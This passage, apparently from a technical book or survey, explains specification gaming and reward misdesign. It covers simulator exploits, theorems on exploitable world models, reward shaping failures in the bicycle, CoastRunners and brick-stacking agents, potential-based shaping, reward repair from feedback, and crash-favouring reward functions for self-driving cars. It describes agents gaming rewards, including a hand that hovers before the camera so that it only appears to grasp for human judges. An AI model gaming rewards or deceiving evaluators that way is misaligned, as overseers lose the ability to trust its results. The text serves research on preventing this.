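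Marc Schoenauer had a similar experience in geophysics. Geologists set off controlled explosions and infer the underground layers from the echoes. Schoenauer's team evolved layouts of rock and scored them by a standard criterion, based on how the waves align. The scores were very high, but the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert said they were unacceptable to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data". Different layouts can produce nearly the same echoes, so a good match doesn't identify the true layout. Geologists also use their knowledge of what layers normally look like, which the criterion left out.

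William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search algorithm found very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. After the physicists patched the model, the next run broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

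A model can be accurate for every arrangement that physicists normally study and still fail in this way. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance $r$, is an example:

$$E(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. At ordinary distances the first term keeps the atoms from collapsing into each other. As $r$ approaches zero, that term levels off at $A$ while the second falls without limit, so the lowest energy belongs to atoms on a single point. Calculations that start from realistic positions rarely get there, because the atoms would first have to cross a high energy barrier. An evolutionary search can place them anywhere. (Punch's collaborators may have used a different formula.)

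One way to tell a faulty simulator from a missing constraint is to ask whether the design would perform as simulated if someone built it. Feldt's brake would wreck the plane, and Sims's twitching swimmers would make little progress. The giant lens would probably focus light as calculated, but nobody would want a lens that size. By this test the carbon result was an error in the model, although a minimum distance between atoms, which physicists took for granted, would also have prevented it.

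A more accurate physics simulator would fix the problems with the brake and the swimmers, but not those with the lens or the rocks, which require more of the expert's knowledge. That knowledge is hard to collect in advance because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to exclude them. Seeing such a solution can at least prompt the expert to state the missing requirement.

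### Why an imperfect model gets some policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses faulty simulators mathematically. A world model is a program, often a trained neural network, that predicts what will happen after each action, so that an agent can train or plan without acting in the real world. The paper represents both the real world and the world model with transition models, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. $T$ is the true transition model and $T'$ is the agent's. The reward function is correct and the same in both. A policy $\pi$ has an expected total discounted reward of $J_T(\pi)$ in the real world and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ in the world model.

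The two are exploitable on a set of policies if it contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

This is a reversal, with $V = J_T$ and $M = J_{T'}$.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. On such a set, $T$ and $T'$ are always exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically.

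The proof compares the gradients of $J_T$ and $J_{T'}$ at a policy $\pi$. The first gives the small change in action probabilities that improves real performance fastest, and the second does the same for performance in the model. If the gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, some small change $v$ raises one of $J_T$ and $J_{T'}$ and lowers the other. For small enough $\epsilon$, the policies $\pi + \epsilon v$ and $\pi - \epsilon v$ then form a reversal.

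The gradients might instead point the same way throughout the open subset. Because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, the gradients would then point the same way everywhere. The two models would therefore rank all policies identically, which is one of the exceptions.

The theorem still holds if we consider only the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin. It also holds for a set of nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and co-workers had earlier proved the matching theorem for reward functions.

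The result guarantees only that at least one reversal exists, which could be tiny and need not lead to a positive gap. A wrong model may produce no reversals on a narrower set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, where a single number sets the policy, mixing 30% uniform noise into every transition leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Comparing only a short list of policies gives a designer some reassurance when the proxy is a reward function. Under a mild condition, every finite list allows a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, for instance by treating two of them as equal, but never reverses the order of any pair. There is no such guarantee for transition models.

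The counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, another in neither, and the third in only one. Every possible transition model ranks the three in the same order, so the guarantee that some model ranks them differently fails. A designer choosing from this list would still be safe, so the counterexample does not show that short lists of policies are dangerous.

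In another example in the paper, a list of only two policies, "always 0" and "always 1", contains a reversal. An agent earns one point per step until it falls into a trap, after which it earns nothing. In reality action 0 is safe and action 1 leads to the trap with probability $\delta$, but the model swaps the two actions and so ranks the policies in the wrong order. Nobody has yet found necessary and sufficient conditions under which a finite list of policies is certain to allow a useful model without reversals.

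### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, it makes sense to ask when large ones are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each:

$$J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') - J_{T'}(\pi) > \varepsilon.$$

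The theorem on safe planning assumes finite numbers of states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. It measures the model's error by $\delta$, the total variation distance between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, taken at the state and action where it is largest. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for a perfect model to 1. The effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ expresses how many steps ahead the discounted rewards matter. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists, on any set of policies, if $h$ is at most

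$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The derivation is short. A known result, the simulation lemma, limits how much the value of any one policy can differ between the two models:

$$|J_T(\pi) - J_{T'}(\pi)| \le B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the definition of $\varepsilon$-exploitable shows that the errors for $\pi$ and $\pi'$ must together exceed $2\varepsilon$. Each error is at most $B$, so this is impossible when $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula.

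With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with an error of 1% is then safe for 11 steps. Planning about ten times as far, to 101 steps, requires an error a hundred times smaller, 0.01%. If the designer plans 100 steps ahead with the 1% model, $B$ is about 50, half of the highest total reward an agent could earn.

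Ruling out large reversals does not by itself limit the gap. The model could be almost indifferent between two policies that differ greatly in reality, and the definition would not count them because it requires both differences to exceed $\varepsilon$. The simulation lemma does give a limit. If $x^*$ is the best policy in reality and $\hat x$ the best in the model, then

$$V(x^*) - V(\hat x) \le \bigl(M(x^*) + B\bigr) - \bigl(M(\hat x) - B\bigr) \le 2B,$$

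because $M(\hat x) \ge M(x^*)$. Within the safe horizon, the gap is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the example with the trap reaches it exactly, but it can be very loose in a particular case. For two randomly generated pairs of models with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

The bound would not have helped Feldt much either. The error $\delta$ is a worst case over all states and actions, so a single overflow that sends the plane to a completely wrong state makes it 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$ steps, however accurate the simulator is elsewhere. A landing can involve more than 30 decisions. Total variation also ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If two positions a millimetre apart count as different states, a deterministic simulator that is always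 off by a millimetre also has an error of 1. To use the bound, a designer needs a model with small errors in probability everywhere, including in states that only a strange policy would visit.

### Search as a way to find bugs

The same behaviour is useful for finding faults. Feldt's search had found an error in the simulator that its programmers had missed, so he decided to build a testing tool that used this ability. His prototype assembles small pieces of test code into new tests, runs them on a program under development and looks for behaviour the developer has not seen before. The developer then decides whether that behaviour is right. In a case study on a small programming task, the tool found problems in both the program and its specification.

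Lehman and colleagues report that a later survey counted this line of work among the important early contributions to search-based software engineering, which uses optimisation to test and improve software. Feldt was one of several pioneers. Researchers had used search to generate test data since the 1970s, and his thesis describes several projects from the 1990s. Nigel Tracey and colleagues, for example, searched for inputs that a program's specification allows but that lead to a forbidden result. They scored each input by how close it came to causing such a result, so loopholes were what they wanted the search to find. They also tried their methods on a real safety-critical system and found inputs that made it raise exceptions.

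An ordinary search for high scores tests a simulator less thoroughly, because it favours only the bugs that raise the score. A bug that makes the task harder may show up only as slow progress. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm took five times as long as before. When they watched it move, they found that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

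Even after the repair, Feldt's evolved braking programs were useful for studying the task itself. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) tested 400 of them on 10,000 landings and mapped how many failed at each combination of mass and speed. Light, fast planes often slowed down too sharply, and heavy, fast ones were hard to stop in time. Some programs did better on one problem but worse on the other, which suggests a real trade-off that a developer could discuss with the client before writing any software.

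Feldt recognised that developers rarely have a simulator so early in a project, and that evolved programs may struggle with different inputs from those that trouble human programmers. Some of the lessons also depend on the simulator being right. None of the programs exceeded the force limit for the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. But his simulator ignored the elasticity of the tape, which can make the plane oscillate and could produce higher peak forces. The cheaper cable would therefore need a test on real equipment first.

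## Rewards for partial progress: a bicycle, a boat race and a block

Feldt's search could compare braking programs from the start, because every simulated landing produced a graded score. When only finishing the task earns a reward, the search faces the bootstrap problem. If a task takes 20 correct moves in a row and the agent picks each one at random from four options, it will succeed about once in $4^{20}$, or roughly a trillion, attempts.

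In reinforcement learning, the usual remedy of partial credit is called reward shaping. The idea comes from behavioural psychology. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up and finally for bringing them. A trainer can change the rewards as the dog improves, but Parr doubts that constant adjustment is practical with robots. If the early rewards stay in place, the robot may earn the most reward by collecting them over and over.

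### A bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent sensed the bicycle's lean and the angle of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn them and how far to shift its weight. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) reports that it learned to balance when its only reward signal was a penalty for falling. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. After about 500 falls on average, the agents could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

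Balancing needed no extra rewards because a beginner falls all the time and can learn from each fall. Reaching a distant goal is harder to learn without them because a beginner almost never gets there. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

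Suppose that the agent earns one unit for each metre by which it gets closer, and nothing for getting farther away. Take a circle 40 m across whose centre is $D$ metres from the goal. If the goal lies outside the circle, the distance to it varies between $D - 20$ and $D + 20$, so each lap contains 40 metres of approach and 40 metres of retreat. The agent earns 40 units and ends up where it started. (If the goal lies inside the circle, a lap earns only $2D$, which is less than 40.)

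A lap is about 126 metres long, so circling earns 0.32 units per metre, while riding straight at the goal earns 1. But if the goal is 400 metres away, the straight ride ends after earning 400 units, and the circling agent matches that total after ten laps. A bonus of 1,000 units for arriving only raises the number of laps needed to 35. Discounting makes later laps worth less, so a large enough bonus could still make the goal the better choice, though the designer would have to work out how large.

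Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, so the agent probably also fell less often while circling. Parr points out that a bonus for staying balanced can have the same effect if turning towards the goal risks a fall. In Parr's other example, a robot footballer given an extra reward for getting the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score.

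The simplest fix is to penalise the agent for riding away from the goal. If $d_t$ is its distance from the goal at step $t$, the extra reward becomes $d_t - d_{t+1}$. Each lap then earns 40 units and loses 40, for a total of zero, while the straight ride still earns 400.

### A boat race for points

The bicycle's designers wrote the faulty reward themselves, whereas the one in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, came with the game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

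Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It didn't need to finish the race to score, on average, 20% higher than human players.

The loophole depended on the targets coming back, since circling would have earned nothing after the first lap if each target had counted only once. Krčah's flipping poles scored nearly ten times better than his jumpers, a gap large enough to prompt a closer look. But a racing agent that scores 20% higher than people looks like an ordinary success, and someone who read only the benchmark results could easily have concluded that it was good at racing.

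### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each trial lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the agent learned to stack if it started with the brick already in its grip, but it learned nothing if the brick started on the table.

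Popov and colleagues then tried rewards for the intermediate stages:

| Stage | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With rewards only for lifting and stacking, the agent learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for getting close helped it learn to grasp much faster, but it still did not learn to stack. It solved the whole task only after the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. The best controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

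Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures. Some agents picked up the brick with a grip that made stacking impossible. Others kept hold of it because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

The published amounts show how this second failure can arise. Holding the brick close to its destination earns up to 0.5 per step. Suppose that $n$ steps remain, that releasing the brick costs $k$ steps without reward, and that the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, after which the agent earns 1 per step. Stacking is worth trying only if

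$$p\,(n - k) > 0.5\,n.$$

With 100 steps left and 10 lost in the release, $p$ must exceed 0.56. An expert that always succeeds should stack, since stacking earns 90 and holding on earns 50. A beginner that succeeds half the time does better by holding on, so it gets little of the practice it needs. In this example the rewards leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to learn.

A third group of agents flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues say only that the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Flipping the brick puts that face on top. Krčah's poles got their scores in much the same way, by swinging their lowest block into the air.

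A Duplo brick is less than 3 cm tall, so one lying upside down on the table would not reach the published threshold. The faulty version probably used a different threshold or formula. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

Popov and colleagues also removed the need for intermediate rewards. They began each trial at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some trials started only a few steps from success. With only the reward for stacking, every agent learned the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This method leaves no partial rewards to exploit, but it requires a person or an existing controller that can demonstrate the task.

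### Extra rewards that cannot change the ranking

The patched bicycle reward is an example of a general method, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

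$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula then gives exactly the patched reward, $d_t - d_{t+1}$.

To see what this does to the total, add up the discounted extra rewards over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots$$

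Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows. The expected total reward of any policy $\pi$ therefore changes from $J(\pi)$ to

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

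The agent's behaviour doesn't affect where it starts, so the last term is the same for every policy and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Potential-based shaping is therefore one of the exceptions to Skalse and co-workers' theorem on reversals between reward functions.

The original proof reaches the same result one action at a time. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, shows the steps. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to

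$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s).$$

Because $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, the action with the highest $Q$ also has the highest $Q'$.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a short row of squares. Each move loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. A round trip of one step forward and one back then earns 1 point, so without discounting, making another round trip before finishing always raises the score. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 per square, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

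Discounting can produce an extra reward even when the bicycle makes no progress. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$ and the bicycle stands still 100 metres from the goal. Its extra reward at each step is $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$. Over an unlimited time, the discounted sum of these rewards is $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal from the same point also collects a discounted total of exactly 100 in extra reward, so standing still has no advantage.

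Some designers leave out the discount and use $d_t - d_{t+1}$ even when $\gamma$ is below 1. The extra rewards then add up to

$$d_0 - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} d_t,$$

which amounts to a small penalty at each step for being far from the goal. This removes most of the incentive to circle, but it can change which policy is best, for instance when the quickest route begins by leading away from the goal.

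If a time limit ends a trial after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and it depends on where the agent is at that moment. The designer can remove this term by treating the end of the trial as a state with zero potential.

### What a good potential does for learning

An extra reward that leaves every ranking unchanged can still speed up learning. The best choice of potential would be $V^*(s)$, the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$. Then $Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. The agent could choose the best action using only the expected reward of the next step. Nobody knows $V^*$ before solving the task, but a rough estimate helps.

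Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent's moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and at random otherwise. They estimated the number of moves still needed by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. In another version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on how many it had already collected.

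The same approach would suit the robot arm. Suppose lifting the brick raises the potential by 0.25. Ignoring the discount, the agent earns 0.25 once when it lifts the brick and loses 0.25 if it drops the brick. It gains nothing by holding on, so an agent early in training has less reason to avoid stacking. Even a potential based on the wrong face of the brick would not make flipping the best policy, as long as the ordinary reward was for stacking and the time limit was handled as above. It would only misdirect the agent for a while. Parr says a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change.

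Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change to the reward function that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. It may not do so in the designer's own environment. For example, Popov and colleagues' final version worked without potential-based rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

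### When the ordinary reward is wrong

The theorem covers only how the shaped reward relates to the ordinary one, not whether the ordinary one matches the intended value. If circling scores higher than finishing under $J$, it also scores higher under $J'$.

The right fix for CoastRunners depends on which reward counts as the ordinary one. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward for an agent that was meant to finish the race. On that view the targets broke the rule, because the boat could return to the same place with more points than before. But OpenAI trained its agent on the game's own score. Adding a potential for progress around the course to that score would have shifted every policy's total by the same amount, so circling would still have earned the most reward. The researchers would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing. A potential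 for progress could then have helped the agent find the finish.

Language models can do some of this work. In 2023 Ma and colleagues published Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 reads a simulator's code and writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent on each, measures the agents with a separate task score, and has GPT-4 revise the most successful program. On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, its reward functions did better than those written by human experts. But people still had to supply the task score used to choose among the reward functions. If that score has a loophole, Eureka will tend to keep reward functions that lead agents to exploit it.

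A designer can quickly check any progress reward, including one that a language model wrote. The designer moves the simulated robot around a loop, back to exactly the state in which it started, and adds up the extra rewards without discounting. If the total is positive, the robot can earn reward by repeating the loop. This check would have exposed the fault in the first bicycle reward before training began.

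### Repairing a reward from feedback

In 2016 OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from circling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm keeps the designer's reward function $\hat r$ and adds a learned correction $g$, so that the agent trains on $\hat r + g$. A correction based on potentials would not work, because a repair has to change the ranking of policies and potentials leave it unchanged.

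The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Record its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written controller or one already in use.
3. Ask which recording in each pair is better.
4. Adjust $g$ to fit the answers.

The reference policy does not have to be good. Its job is to provide a contrast when the trained policy has found a loophole.

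For step 4, the method assumes that a judge prefers recording $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total corrected reward of a recording. Many corrections could explain the same answers. Suppose that circling scores 120 and finishing scores 100, but the judge prefers finishing. The algorithm could lower the first score or raise the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards lowering the first by minimising

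$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\bigr].$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to a recording's reward. The first term measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the judge's answers. The second discourages changes to pairs that the designer's reward already ranked correctly. For pairs that the designer's reward ranked incorrectly, the third discourages changes to the preferred recording, so most of the correction applies to the other one. For the boat, this means subtracting more than 20 points from the reward for circling.

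The design is based on a guess that reward functions usually fail by giving too much reward to a few kinds of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most of the examples in a well-known collection of reward-hacking cases fit this pattern. Because the guess can be wrong, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so the preferences gradually come to dominate.

On a set of benchmarks that provoke reward hacking, the method consistently did better than learning a reward function from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons. It also beat the method of Cao and colleagues (2025), which adds a learned correction without the two extra terms. For a variant that explores more widely, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a limit on the total value lost during learning that matches an earlier method's limit up to a constant factor. The proof requires a finite table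 of states and a true total reward that is a weighted sum of known features, so a designer who could list those features would already know a good deal about the intended value.

A formula generated the preferences in the experiments, so the results are little evidence of how well the method copes with human mistakes. People can misjudge what they see, as in a case that Krakovna and colleagues recount. A simulated hand was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

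## Reward functions written for self-driving cars

The designers of the bicycle, boat and brick rewards noticed the faults only after their agents had exploited them. A designer can find some faults before training by calculating the reward for a few imagined outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published reward functions. They found that most of the functions they could score give more reward to a drive that ends in a crash than to a car that stays parked.

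"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one that Knox and his colleagues found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers behind them. Only one of the ten publications had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a trial.

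### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 clearly use shaping, 2 more arguably |
| Ordering of outcomes | 7 of 9 fail |
| Tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 fail |
| Loopholes that agents learn | one reported case |
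| Missing aims | no count |
| Aims counted twice | no count |
| Design by trial and error | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 |

The shaped functions reward habits such as staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies to a car that moves over to avoid a pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the ten chosen for close study, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or came with a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. In the one reported loophole, which was mild, a racing car missed the best line round the track because its reward kept it in the middle.

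### A crash, a parked car and a safe trip

The ordering check compares three outcomes: the car stays parked, completes the trip safely, or drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost everyone would rank the safe trip first and the crash last.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator, used this reward at each step:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o).$$

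Here $\Delta d$ is progress in metres, $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in km/h and $\Delta c$ is the change in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1. The changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the other lane are $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$. Wrecking the car completely lowers the reward by 0.00002 points, the same as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a 1 km route and ends up in the other lane gets $500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$ points, while a parked car gets none.

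Knox and colleagues estimated all three totals for nine of the ten functions. (In the tenth task, a collision appears to be impossible.)

| Task | Crash halfway ($C$) | Parked ($I$) | Safe trip ($S$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City driving, 2017 (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving, 2020, another team | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
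| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the last row, their appendix prints −516, but the reward function it describes gives about −2,342, which fits their final result.)

Only the last two functions score the crash lower than the parked car. Knox and colleagues point out that real-world safety standards don't apply to the racing game, but the other six functions that failed were written for simulated road driving. The totals depend on assumptions about speed and route length, though most of the margins are wide. They also leave out discounting, which would rarely correct the ranking, because the crash comes at the end of the drive and discounting shrinks its penalty more than the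 rewards before it.

Each failure proves that a reversal exists, but not that a trained car will crash, since all nine functions give the safe trip the highest score. The reversal matters when no safe trip is available, for example on an icy night when the car should stay where it is.

### How much crashing beats staying parked

In practice, setting out is a gamble. Suppose that a policy crashes on a fraction $p$ of its trips and completes the rest safely. Its expected score is $(1-p)S + pC$. Setting this equal to the score for staying parked, $I$, and solving for $p$ gives the indifference point:

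$$p = \frac{S - I}{S - C}.$$

Any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher than a parked car. With $S = 100$, $I = 0$ and $C = -100$, the indifference point is $100/200 = 0.5$, so a policy that crashes on 49% of its trips still beats staying parked. For the seven functions that fail the ordering check, the formula gives a number above 1, which means that even a certain crash scores higher than parking. (Knox and colleagues use $p$ for the probability of success instead.)

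To compare this with human drivers, convert it into distance. At the indifference point there are $(1-p)/p$ safe trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. For trips of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

$$D = L\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac12\right) = L\left(\frac{I - C}{S - I} + \frac12\right).$$

With 10 km trips, the example allows a crash every 15 km.

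The human figures come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties had one every 511,000 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old has 37 times the usual risk, or about one crash every 3,000 km. They use the crash rates of drunk and sober teenagers as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since the law allows sober teenagers to drive but not drunk ones.

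All nine functions break even at a higher crash rate than the drunk teenager's. The intersection function breaks even at a crash on 17% of trips, or one every 0.11 km. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, breaks even at 3.8%, or one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues put that at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, though it seems to be nearly 3,000 times based on the figures above. For the invented function to break even at the sober teenager's rate of one crash every 112,000 km, with 10 km trips, $C$ would have to be about −1.1 million.

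The comparison is rough, partly because police reports miss small bumps that a simulator counts. More importantly, $D$ is a break-even point, not a target, so a safer policy still scores higher. Human drivers should also be safer than their own break-even point.

Knox and colleagues suggest combining the terms of a reward function by expressing each in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than staying at home, and a fatal crash kills one person, the break-even point is one fatal crash every 5.8 million km. Drivers aged 16 and 17 are involved in a fatal crash about once every 43 million km. Human crash rates are therefore a stricter standard than a reward function needs to meet, but probably not thousands of times stricter.

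A reward function can pass both checks and still contain reversals. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the fraction of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50%, though most passengers would prefer the second. If the first service took its passengers 51% of the way, it would score higher than the one most passengers prefer, which is a reversal. No crash penalty would correct this, because neither service crashes.

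Looking for the remaining faults by hand is slow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions. According to the review, checking by hand for unintentionally rewarded behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### Why trial and error hides these faults

Designers who work by trial and error train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward function's weights and train again. This removes faults that the agent displays, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes. But if the agent can always find a safe route in its simulator, it never has to choose between parking and a likely crash, so the designers never see which the reward function favours.

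In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

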